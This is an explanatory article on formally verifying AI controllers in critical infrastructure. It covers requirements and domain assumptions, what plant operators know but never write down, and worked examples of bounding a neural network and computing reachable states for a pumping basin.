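# Formally verified AI controllers in critical infrastructure: incomplete specifications and operators' unwritten knowledge

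## AI controllers, requirements and proofs in infrastructure

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of how the system should behave. Chip designers and railway signalling engineers have relied on it for decades. Researchers now apply it to machine-learned software that runs, or could run, pumps, valves and power grids. Proof is appealing here because engineers can't let a gas plant fail repeatedly to learn how it fails. But a proof covers only what somebody wrote down, and operators keep a plant safe partly through knowledge that no document contains.

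### The control loop and the control room

In a sewage pumping station, wastewater collects in a basin, and a sensor measures the water level. A controller, the software that reads sensors and sets actuators, compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint) and changes the speed of a pump, the actuator in this example. The pump lowers the water level, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Engineers call the physical system under control, such as a pumping station or a reactor, the plant.

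Most industrial loops use a PID controller. Write e(t) for the gap between setpoint and measurement at time t. The controller then computes its command as

u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t)dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

so that the pump responds to the present error, to the error that has piled up so far, and to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers and can explain each of them. A learned controller, one that machine learning has produced, puts a fitted function in the same place, often with thousands of parameters that nobody can explain one by one.

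A large site has hundreds or thousands of loops. Operators in a control room follow them on screens, answer alarms, change setpoints and, when a loop behaves oddly, switch it to manual and work the valve themselves. The computers and networks that monitor and control the physical process go by the name of operational technology (OT), as opposed to the IT of the offices. Engineers commonly sort the equipment of a site into numbered layers, known as the Purdue model. In joint guidance from 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government agencies for cyber security, give examples of AI for each layer:

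| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | They supply the data on which models train |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including the operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
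| 3 | Site-wide supervision and archives of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of plant data |

The agencies list both established and potential uses, so the table is not a count of actual deployments. It still shows fairly clearly that the uses for predictive models are close to the machinery, while those for language models are mostly office work. Very few of the uses in the right-hand column involve direct control of physical equipment.

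### Advice, setpoint optimization and direct control

What happens to an AI system's output in a plant greatly affects what can be proved about the system.

An AI system may only advise operators. Evonik, a German chemicals company, described such a system in November 2026. Its COMPAS software is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, notably for producing 1-butene, a raw material that is hard to separate from similar molecules. The developers ran more than a million operating scenarios through a simulation based on physics and laboratory data and checked against real operating data. They then trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. A dashboard shows operators which operating point would save energy while keeping the product within its quality limits, and the operators decide. In the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by about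 6%. Such plants have traditionally run with a margin to maintain product quality in all conditions, and COMPAS helps operators reduce it. The operators must still judge whether a particular margin was waste or addressed a problem missing from the simulation.

In setpoint optimization, the software sets the targets itself, and ordinary PID loops control the process to meet them. COMPAS already calculates the best operating point under current conditions, so connecting its output to the loops would make it a setpoint optimizer. The model would not have to change, but the operator could no longer reject its targets.

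Direct control goes further, because the learned controller takes over the loop. In October 2025 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, reported a deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated AI agents that run the removal of acid gases there. They use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, and they learned on a simulator. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and tied them into its existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions stayed in force. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Cook (2025) reports 10–15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs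 the acid gases), about 5% less use of electricity, and less manual intervention. Less manual intervention is mostly a benefit, but it also gives operators fewer occasions to apply their judgment to the process.

A year later, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that its CENTUM plant control system would include AI functions, this technique among them, as standard from 19 November 2026. An AI block calculates the commands inside the field control station, the computer that executes the loops, and the operator follows it from the usual console as if it were a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). This is level 1 work in the Purdue model, and more ambitious than the agencies' examples for that level. The technique started by running two valves on one distillation column at a Japanese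 chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant formally adopted it in 2023. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but it is unclear how many of their owners will upgrade and switch the function on.

AI adoption appears more cautious in electricity grids. Yu (2026), in *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, drew on more than 80 survey responses and 40 expert interviews for the British government and found that AI was used in forecasting, maintenance, planning and grid operation, but that this use was "partial rather than systemic". Yu judged autonomy, meaning software that executes certain grid operations by itself within defined limits, to be neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. Public money is nevertheless going into AI for control rooms. Britain's system operator has a control-room project called Volta, and the US Department of Energy is funding tools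 that support grid operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

The vocabulary for stating what a proof about such a controller covers is older than the controllers. Zave, a computer scientist, recalls that she and her colleague Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were. Their answer appeared in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It rests on three kinds of statement, for which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives short definitions. Applied to the pumping station, they look like this:

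- A requirement (R) states what people want to be true in the world because of the machine: "the basin does not overflow".
- A domain assumption (D) states what is true of the plant or its surroundings whatever the software does: "both pumps together remove water faster than the inlet can deliver it".
- A specification (S) states how the controller must behave, in terms that a programmer can implement directly: "while the level reading is above three metres, run both pumps".

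The requirement is about water. The specification is about a number in a computer's memory and a command on a wire. Only domain assumptions can join the two, for instance the assumption that the number matches the water. Zave and Jackson's rule states what a finished piece of requirements work must achieve:

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left, so if the plant is as D describes it and the controller behaves as S prescribes, then R holds. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) insists that the requirement must be deducible from the written assumptions and the specification, with no further knowledge of the environment. A deduction that also relies on the reader knowing how the station behaves in a hard frost does not meet this standard.

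Jackson's example is a lift, and his numbers allow a small proof. The requirement, R, is that the car stops within half an inch of the floor that a passenger has called it to. The specification, S, is that the software sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits until the sensor at that floor turns on, and switches the motor off. The assumptions that matter are that the car can only travel vertically from one floor to the next, that the sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and that a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. As the car rises, the sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. If we ignore the software's reaction time, the motor stops at that point, and the car coasts 8 inches and halts 0.25 inches below the floor. This is within half an inch, so R holds.

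Then the brake wears, and the car coasts 10 inches. It stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and somebody trips. The software has done exactly what S prescribes, so a programmer looking for a bug will find none. The proof contains no error either, but it no longer applies to this lift because one line of D is false. The sensor has turned off again because the car has moved past its range. This is a sign of the overshoot, but S specifies no response to it.

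Engineers can make the specification cover more, so that less depends on assumptions. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, discuss traffic lights that never show green in two crossing directions. This prevents collisions only if drivers obey the lights, cars work and the power stays on. Where power cuts are common, a backup battery can flash red in all directions. Steel walls that rise out of the road on red would stop disobedient drivers, but the walls would need power too. Designers therefore have to weigh the likelihood and harm of each assumption failing against the expense of guarding against it, and they can do this only for assumptions they have thought of.

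Machine learning makes S and D harder to write down. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, point out that a learned component gets its behavior from data, so its specification is often incomplete and many of its domain assumptions stay implicit in the training set. They tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They propose that developers can respond to each such failure by changing the system (a new S), refining what they ask of it (a new R), or stating that it must not operate in, say, extreme fog (a new D). The search covers only the variations included in the scenario generator, and Bennaceur and colleagues say that they do not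 claim completeness.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, splits each into two questions. The verification questions are whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification, together with the facts about the domain, yields the requirements. If these are all stated precisely enough, both questions have objective answers, and a computer could in principle find them. In practice, Easterbrook notes, people usually check the second by hand, if at all. The validation questions are whether the engineers have discovered all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain. A computer cannot settle these by proof, because they compare a text with the world, about which competent people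 may disagree. Jackson gives a reason to expect that they will never be fully settled, which is that any general statement about a physical environment is open to an unlimited number of exceptions. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) concludes from a survey of the research that the answers depend heavily on knowledge of the field.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime protection of systems that join software to physical processes. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Of the topic labels they assigned to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned how the mathematical model simplifies the system and how far it can be trusted. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a controller that misreads its plant is unlikely to keep it safe. Assumptions about human behavior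 were among the rarest, partly because the review excluded research on how people interact with such systems. The selection does not explain the low figure for sensing, and they conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensors without saying so. In their account, a guarantee about a model holds for a real installation only if every assumption behind it is true there. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that verified properties of a model are of practical use only when someone has connected them to the requirements for the whole system.

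Better proof tools cannot solve the remaining problem. A proof covers S under D, but part of D and part of R exist only in what operators do. Suppose a dairy upstream of the pumping station rinses its tanks on Thursday nights. Foam spreads over the basin, the ultrasonic level reading freezes, and the night operator, who has seen this before, starts the second pump by hand. She also holds the flow down until morning, because a surge would upset the treatment works downstream. She has never written down either habit, and nobody has asked her to. An engineer who interviews the managers, reads the manuals and proves a new AI controller correct will have a D in which the level reading is accurate and an R that omits surges. The proof will be sound, but the basin may still overflow on a Thursday night. Jackson adds that D has to describe the plant as it will be once the new system is running, and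 human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. For example, an operator may stop noticing the foam after a year or two of not working the pumps.

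## What operators know that written requirements leave out

The night operator at the pumping station could explain both of her habits in two sentences. She may also know things she could not explain, such as how a pump sounds a week before it fails. Both kinds of knowledge are tacit operator knowledge, meaning what operators know and act on but have not written down, and in part cannot put into words. An engineer can learn about the foam and the surge from a good interview. Capturing the sound of the pump takes a microphone and a fair amount of work, and some of what a crew knows may never fit into a specification.

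### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who began with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how we do it. Polanyi admitted that it was hard to say exactly what this means. It may mean that we cannot tell everything we know at once, or that some of it can never be put into words.

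In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Harry Collins, a sociologist, divides tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of writing it down:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. The Thursday foam belongs here.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge rests on social judgments that depend on context, and people pick it up by living or working in a group. An operator uses it when she hears from the tone of a handover that the last shift does not trust a repair.

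Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* applies Collins's division of tacit knowledge to medical consultations. Henry explains that, for Collins, people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge fully explicit, but not collective knowledge. Polanyi gave a formula for riding a bicycle, in which a rider who leans by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by this formula, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might.

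*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success at cycling reveals nothing about what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins has shifted from discussing the knowledge to discussing the task. The objection seems right about knowledge, but it matters less for a specification, which has to describe the task and need not explain how the operator understands it.

Relational knowledge can therefore go into the documents almost as it is, usually as a domain assumption ("the level reading is wrong when foam covers the basin") or an extra requirement ("the flow to the treatment works does not surge"). Somatic knowledge can go in once engineers have a sensor for whatever the operator's body responds to and a rule for interpreting the signal. With collective knowledge, engineers can write down individual judgments but not the general rule behind them. One of Henry's patients could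 easily explain that her doctor was much kinder than the previous one, but her explanation doesn't provide a formula for kindness. Similarly, a specification can list the repairs that operators distrusted, but the next repair they distrust will probably be different. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes that collective knowledge exists, on the ground that Collins's evidence is only about people interacting with one another. Even so, somebody would have to trace those interactions, so the practical difficulty is much the same.

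In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design, and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Scientists who copied a working laser made the top lead short, as the design required, without knowing that the length mattered. It is debatable whether this counts as knowledge, since nobody was aware of it. But a plant may well be safe for reasons that nobody there knows, and interviews can't reveal those.

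### Engine rooms and control rooms

Ship engine rooms offer examples of somatic knowledge. In *Human Expertise as Technology*, Christiansen (2025) used cognitive task analysis, which draws on concrete cases to identify the cues people react to and how they reason from them. He asked three Norwegian chief engineers to imagine entering an engine room they knew well and realizing that something was wrong, though no alarm had sounded. The engineers described faults that somebody on board had noticed before the monitoring system did. They had heard a bad gearbox bearing, a missing tooth on a thruster's gear wheel and a faulty air compressor. They had felt the heat of an overloaded thruster on the way to its compartment, and smelled small fuel leaks, which the monitoring systems almost never caught.

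One chief engineer judged a ship's ventilation by how hard he had to pull the engine-room door, which depends on the air pressure inside. An unusual pull could mean that someone had wired the fans to run backwards. Another chief engineer, far from the engine, could tell from the vibration that his ship was approaching port too fast. The speed regulator had stuck at full throttle, and he telephoned the bridge seconds before the mate on duty noticed.

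Christiansen condenses these cases into a formula:

V = |Q| · Δf/Δt

Here f is a physical quantity such as sound or temperature, Δf/Δt is how fast it changes, Q is the observer's experience, and V measures how readily the observer detects the fault. A sensor can measure Δf/Δt, provided that engineers compare sounds recorded at the same engine load. Christiansen first treats Q as a single number and later as a vector that includes the observer's physical shape and a "tacit dimension", but gives no way of measuring it. The formula therefore includes the observer's unwritten knowledge without specifying what it is. The engineers also described a feel that combined several senses, which Christiansen did not manage to model. One conversation involving three men, all now lecturers who are used to explaining themselves, cannot establish how often people detect faults before the alarms do. However,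 the individual faults are specific enough for an engineer to look for sensors that would detect them.

Operators develop tacit knowledge even in control rooms, where they are kept away from most sounds and smells. In the 1990s Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns studied 27 operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation, with more than 200 hours of observation and interviews (*Operator monitoring during normal operations*, 1997). Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, reports that monitoring was closer to problem-solving, though from the outside it looks like waiting for something to happen. Operators found ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, make important information stand out, and create information the designers had not planned to provide. The researchers called this "finishing the design".

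Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, cite Canadian fieldwork in which operators changed setpoints and alarm levels to cope with the limits of the interface. An engineer who later copies one of these values into a specification has no way of seeing that it was a workaround. Better screens do not seem to remove the need for such workarounds. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room and found many of the same strategies, which the operators mostly carried out by different means.

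Carvalho and colleagues filmed five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for 40 hours. They spent 24 hours in the real control room, during a shutdown, tests and a start-up, and 16 in the training simulator. Each licensed operator carried a small recorder in his pocket. The researchers were looking for what they called micro-incidents, events that disrupt normal operation and push a crew off the prescribed course.

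During the shutdown, a crew followed the procedure and switched off two of the four reactor coolant pumps. The pressure rose from 33 to 36 bar, and the operators did not know why. The automation had a limit of 34 bar, so it blocked one of the three circuits removing heat from the reactor. This happened at the end of a shift, so operators from two crews discussed whether to open a breaker and bypass the block. One of the arriving operators remembered that last time they had lowered the pressure, and he knew "a trick" for doing it by hand. They sprayed water into the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the coolant's pressure. The pressure fell by about 2 bar and the circuit came back.

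In Zave and Jackson's terms, the automation met its specification, S, which was to block the circuit above 34 bar, and a proof of that would have succeeded. The requirement, R, was to cool the reactor down, and progress depended on an operator's memory of an earlier shutdown. The limit may have been too tight, the pressure transmitters may have been inaccurate, or the plant may not have needed the block at that moment. The people who could have settled this worked for the vendor, the engineering department or the regulator. Carvalho and colleagues add that crews share knowledge like this operator's only when the same situation comes up again.

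Procedures are much stricter in an emergency, but crews still have to add to them. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analyzed 38 simulator runs at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each. In a number of runs, the crew handled something the procedures did not fully address by forming its own picture of the situation and planning ahead.

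### Seven kinds of omitted knowledge

These studies allow a rough classification of what the documents leave out, and two more sources add detail. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes field operators, who walk around the site, as human sensors who check whether the instruments are right. She also shows a refinery control room whose window lets operators see the weather and prepare for its effects, though it is no use for watching the process. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, return to the Brazilian control room and add new cases, including a leaking tank, to those of 2006. All the examples in the table except the weather come from the Brazilian plant.

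| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the documents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of particular equipment | Switching off two coolant pumps raises the pressure enough to block a cooling circuit | A domain assumption about the pressure rise |
| Sensors known to mislead | At very low feedwater flow, small variations produce false signals | The range in which the reading is valid |
| Seasonal and local conditions | Refinery operators watch the weather and prepare for its effect on the process | Assumptions about how weather changes the plant |
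| Unwritten margins | Before lowering the pressure to 80 bar in an emergency, check how close the coolant is to boiling | A requirement to stay clear of boiling |
| Order and timing of actions | Instrument tests on a reactor that is still hot set off alarms and block cooling circuits | A condition on when tests may start, with the reason |
| Informal coordination | A field operator telephones about a leaking tank whose level has no alarm in the control room | A new alarm, or a duty to report |
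| When to break a procedure | Leave a pump connected during a leak test because a locked valve already isolates it | The purpose of each step |

The kinds of unwritten knowledge overlap in practice. The false signals appeared during a start-up, at 12.5% reactor power, when a value in the automation began to oscillate. The reactor operator halted the power increase and called an instrument technician, who recognized the pattern. The feedwater flow was so low that its small variations were upsetting the reading. Only more power would raise the flow, so the crew decided to increase power by 5% and see whether the oscillation stopped, which it did. No document provides for raising the power of a large reactor to find out whether a reading settles. The crew also relied on the technician's knowledge of the sensor to judge that they could depart from the written procedure.

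Most rows of the table describe relational knowledge, which an engineer who knew what to ask could write down. Informal coordination is harder to write down. During the shutdown, a foreman remarked that a boiler was "theoretically" available, and his colleagues understood that he had doubts about it. A new alarm can replace one particular telephone call, but not this kind of remark. The evidence is weakest for seasonal conditions, because 40 hours of filming cannot cover a winter.

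### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers use "work as imagined" for the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it, and "work as done" for what people actually do on shift. Carvalho and colleagues draw a similar distinction between prescribed and actual work. An engineer who builds a specification from manuals and procedures formalizes work as imagined, so the proof applies to a plant in which every step fits the next.

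The leak test in the last row of the table is a small example of steps that did not fit. The test procedure required operators to disconnect a pump electrically, but the pump was already off, and its outlet valve was closed and locked. Disconnecting it would also have forced them to repeat a pump test that takes about eight hours. The plant had run that test the day before and had not scheduled another. Different groups of specialists, in different organizations and at different times, had written the operation manual, the test procedure and the schedule. The foreman kept asking what the procedure writer had been worried about. After about 20 minutes and a look at the engineering diagrams, the crew left the pump connected.

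When a crew sorts out a conflict like this, the procedure appears to have worked. Carvalho and colleagues, citing the French management researcher Hatchuel, write that the people who wrote the procedure take the finished job as proof that its content and timing were right, even though the operators had to juggle competing tasks to finish it. Managers therefore hear less about the gaps in a procedure when operators are good at filling them.

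Operators also avoid discussing some of their shortcuts formally, and Carvalho and colleagues think this is because they fear blame. After an accident, investigators tend to blame whoever departed from the procedure, even if the same departure had worked many times before. The researchers saw this fear in the simulator, where a crew was following an emergency procedure that required lowering the pressure to 80 bar and gave no conditions. The instructor interrupted and told the crew to check the pressure and temperature curve first. The operators understood why at once, but replied that they would be in serious trouble if they did not follow procedures.

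This gap between written procedures and actual work is probably not unique to Brazil. In Canada, an assessment of training at the Pickering power station, initiated by the AECB, then the country's nuclear regulator, found that what field operators did was not always consistent with what was on paper. Guides for control-room design may contain the same mistake, because according to Carvalho and colleagues they are based on the assumption that the tasks in the procedures match the real work. Recorded plant data help only in part. A log of the blocked cooling circuit would contain the pressure, the use of the spray and the time, but not the earlier shutdown that gave the operator the idea.

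### Wrong beliefs and unsafe habits

Operators also believe things that are false, and an engineer who writes down everything operators do will formalize their mistakes too. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analyzed recordings of five licensed crews of three to five people in a Norwegian simulator. The crews faced two emergencies in which following the procedures was not enough.

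In one simulated emergency, a small leak opened in a steam generator. Eight minutes later a second steam generator began to leak and then ruptured fully. The crews had to isolate both generators to keep radioactive material out of the atmosphere. Operators know that a large rupture can raise the radiation readings at neighboring generators, an effect they call shine. The effect is real and common, and it belongs in the table under sensors known to mislead. Here, knowing about shine misled the operators by giving them a plausible reason to dismiss the smaller leak. Three of the five crews carried on as if only one generator was leaking at any given time. A fourth changed its mind only when a field operator, played by the experimenters, phoned in the radiation results for both generators.

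The best crew in this emergency considered several explanations, spoke of a ruptured "generator or generators", and kept seeking information until they got it. An experienced operator and trainer gave this crew an average of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the worst crew 2.7. Two members of the worst crew suggested several times that they test the other generator, but their supervisor disagreed and the crew did not act on the idea. An interviewer who asked only the supervisor would have recorded a confident but wrong belief.

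Andersen and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits one's beliefs and discount the rest. They also suspect that the crews misapplied their expertise, since they came from plants in a different country from the simulated one and may have relied on habits that worked at home. This second explanation is more speculative because nobody tested the same crews on their own plants. They acknowledge that the study, with five crews and one rater, is exploratory.

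Following the written procedures was not enough either. In the steam generator emergency, all five crews made some effort to get local samples, but four gave up after entering the emergency procedures, which did not ask for a diagnosis. In the other emergency, several crews chose not to look for the leaks because no procedure required it. The two crews that did look were generally no slower in working through the procedures. One of them got the highest score, while the other lost points for its attempt to isolate one leak and for the way it cooled the reactor.

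The Brazilian crews also made mistakes when they departed from written procedures. The test procedure for certain instruments required the reactor to be shut down and cold. Reaching that state takes at least six hours, but the schedule put the tests right after the shutdown. The supervisor asked why the reactor had to be cold, got no clear answer and let the tests begin. The alarms went off constantly, the automation blocked parts of the cooling system, and the reactor operator could no longer tell whether the test or a real fault was to blame. The supervisor stopped the tests after two hours, tried again later and had to stop them again. He told the researchers afterwards that he should not have authorized the tests and had done so because the plant had so little time for the shutdown. In this case the procedure writer knew the reason for a requirement, but nobody had explained it to the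 crew.

Hearsay can also mislead. The panel operator on the same shutdown had heard about a scaffold near one of the boilers, so he doubted that the boiler was ready and started the other one, which failed. The first boiler had been available, as its closed work permit showed. On one ship, a chief engineer heard a faulty inlet valve, decided to do nothing and lost the engine. Christiansen's three chiefs thought that an engineer should not stay on one ship for more than three years, because people get too comfortable.

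Sound knowledge can also go out of date. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who reported that an increasingly volatile power system demands more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from experience with too many tools and outdated systems. The questionnaire covered attitudes, so it does not show which rules of thumb have stopped working. Still, operators who learned their trade on a steadier grid may have a good feel for conditions that are now rare. This problem is separate from the skills operators lose when automation takes over the tasks that kept them in practice.

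An engineer who collects operators' habits also needs to collect the reasons for them, because other people can check a reason. The habit "Ignore the readings at the other generator, they are only shine" was wrong in the simulator. A physicist can test the domain assumption that a large rupture and a second leak each raise the readings at the other generators. A specification based on that assumption would require a sample before anyone rules out a second leak.

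## What a proof about a learned controller establishes

Once engineers have written down a specification and its domain assumptions, they can try to prove that a learned controller keeps the plant safe. This is hard because most learned controllers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes on a number. An engineer can reason by hand about the one equation that describes the water in a basin, but not about thousands of these weights.

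Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, get around this by dividing the proof in two. Write N for the network, C for the conventional software around it and W for a mathematical model of the plant, so that W(C(N)) is the whole system. S is the specification and R the requirement, as before. The task is to find an S that makes both halves of this line true:

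S(N) and, for every controller f, S(f) ⇒ R(W(C(f)))

The left half is the claim that the network meets the specification. A solver built for neural networks can check this by calculation. The right half is the claim that any controller meeting the specification keeps the plant safe. People can prove this with ordinary mathematics, without looking inside the network. W contains all the domain assumptions.

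### A basin with one pump

An invented station, simpler than the one with the foam, has a basin with a floor of 50 m² and vertical walls 5.5 m high. Water flows in at no more than 0.5 m³/s, and a single pump removes 0.6 m³/s. Every 60 seconds the controller decides whether the pump runs until the next decision. The requirement is that the level never exceeds 5 m. The specification is that the pump must run whenever the level at a decision is above 4.4 m.

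Between two decisions, the level changes by (inflow − outflow) × 60 / 50 metres. With the pump off, it rises by at most 0.5 × 60 / 50 = 0.6 m. With the pump on, it falls by at least (0.6 − 0.5) × 60 / 50 = 0.12 m.

Now suppose the level is at or below 5 m when the controller makes a decision. If it is at most 4.4 m, the pump may stay off, and the water rises to at most 5 m before the next decision. If it is above 4.4 m, the pump runs and the level falls. In both cases the level stays at or below 5 m until the next decision a minute later. "Level ≤ 5 m" is therefore an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds for as long as the station runs.

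This is the right half of Daggitt and colleagues' formula. How the controller reaches its decision doesn't matter. A float switch or a neural network would satisfy it, as long as the pump runs whenever the water level is above 4.4 m.

### Bounding the network's outputs

The left half requires a calculation about the particular network. Let this one have two hidden neurons, a and b, and an output y, and let the pump run when y is greater than zero:

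a = max(0, h − 4.3)

b = max(0, h − 4.6)

y = a − 0.5·b

Testing can't prove that the pump always runs between 4.4 m and 5 m, because there are infinitely many levels in that range. A verifier instead puts the whole interval through the network at once. For h between 4.4 and 5.0, a lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and b between 0 and 0.4. Combining the smallest a with the largest b gives y ≥ 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that the pump always runs. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses the value of a for a low basin and the value of b for a full one.

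So the verifier splits the interval at 4.7 m and bounds y on each part separately. In the lower part, a is at least 0.1 and b is at most 0.1, which gives y ≥ 0.05. In the upper part, a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.4, which gives y ≥ 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so the pump runs at every level from 4.4 m to 5 m, including levels that nobody has tested.

Real verifiers do this with much better bounds. They typically describe each neuron's range by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so they lose less at every layer, and they split the problem wherever the bounds are still too loose. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools combine these two techniques and run them on graphics processors. The organizers scored 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. A year earlier,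 Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had reported 8 teams and 25 sets. These are some of the 2026 results that bear on control, with one large image classifier for comparison:

| Problem set | What the tools had to prove or refute | Cases | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft in given kinds of encounter | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
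| Power flow | Predicted grid settings exceed the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 69 | 62 proved, 6 refuted |
| Drone stability | A controller brings a small drone back towards its target state | 80 | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| Safety certificates | A safe region exists from which the system never leaves | 12 | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| VGG-16 | Small changes to pixels do not change an image's label | 18 | 18 proved |

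Properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, have been proved, so size alone no longer puts a network out of reach. But those proofs cover only small neighborhoods around particular images. The safety certificates have to hold over an entire range of operating states, and they cover networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems with two to six state variables. A plant with hundreds of control loops is far larger. Some image classifiers are also still hard to verify. The winning tool solved 38 of 60 cases in a set that the organizers chose for its difficulty.

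The entries on power and drones also depend on simplifications of the physical system. The power-flow networks predict how a grid should run for a given load, and the tools vary the load slightly around a case with a known solution. According to the problem's proposers, this variation does not exactly match physical laws. In the drone problem, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion stands in for the drone, so a proof of stability applies to the imitation rather than to the drone itself.

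Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Another established tool, nnenum, gave 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The organizers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Writing a good verifier has evidently become much easier. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its makers call "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote it at their prompting. It solved 3,108 cases in the main track against the winner's 3,164.

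### Following the loop through time

A person found the invariant of the basin by looking at the numbers. In plants with more variables there may be no obvious invariant, and engineers then let a tool calculate where the system can go. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the formulas. In slightly simplified form, X₀ is the set of possible starting states, Xₖ is the set of states the system could be in at the k-th decision, and Tube(Xₖ) contains everything the system could pass through before the next decision. The states reachable in T steps are

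Reach(T) = Tube(X₀) ∪ Tube(X₁) ∪ … ∪ Tube(X_{T−1})

If U is the set of unsafe states, the controller is safe for T steps when Reach(T) and U share no states. It is safe forever if, in addition, some set Xₖ₊₁ lies inside Xₖ, because from then on the system cannot reach any new states.

The least active controller that the basin's specification allows starts the pump only when the level is above 4.4 m. In this example, that controller runs the basin from a starting level between 3.5 m and 3.9 m, and the inflow can take any value from zero to 0.5 m³/s.

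1. The pump is off, so after one minute the level is between 3.5 m and 4.5 m.
2. From levels up to 4.4 m, the pump stays off and the water can reach 5.0 m. From 4.4–4.5 m the pump runs and the level drops to somewhere between 3.68 m and 4.38 m. Together these give 3.5–5.0 m.
3. From levels up to 4.4 m the result is again 3.5–5.0 m. From 4.4–5.0 m the pump brings the level down to 3.68–4.88 m. Together these give 3.5–5.0 m, the same set as before.

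The calculation can stop here, with a guarantee that has no time limit.

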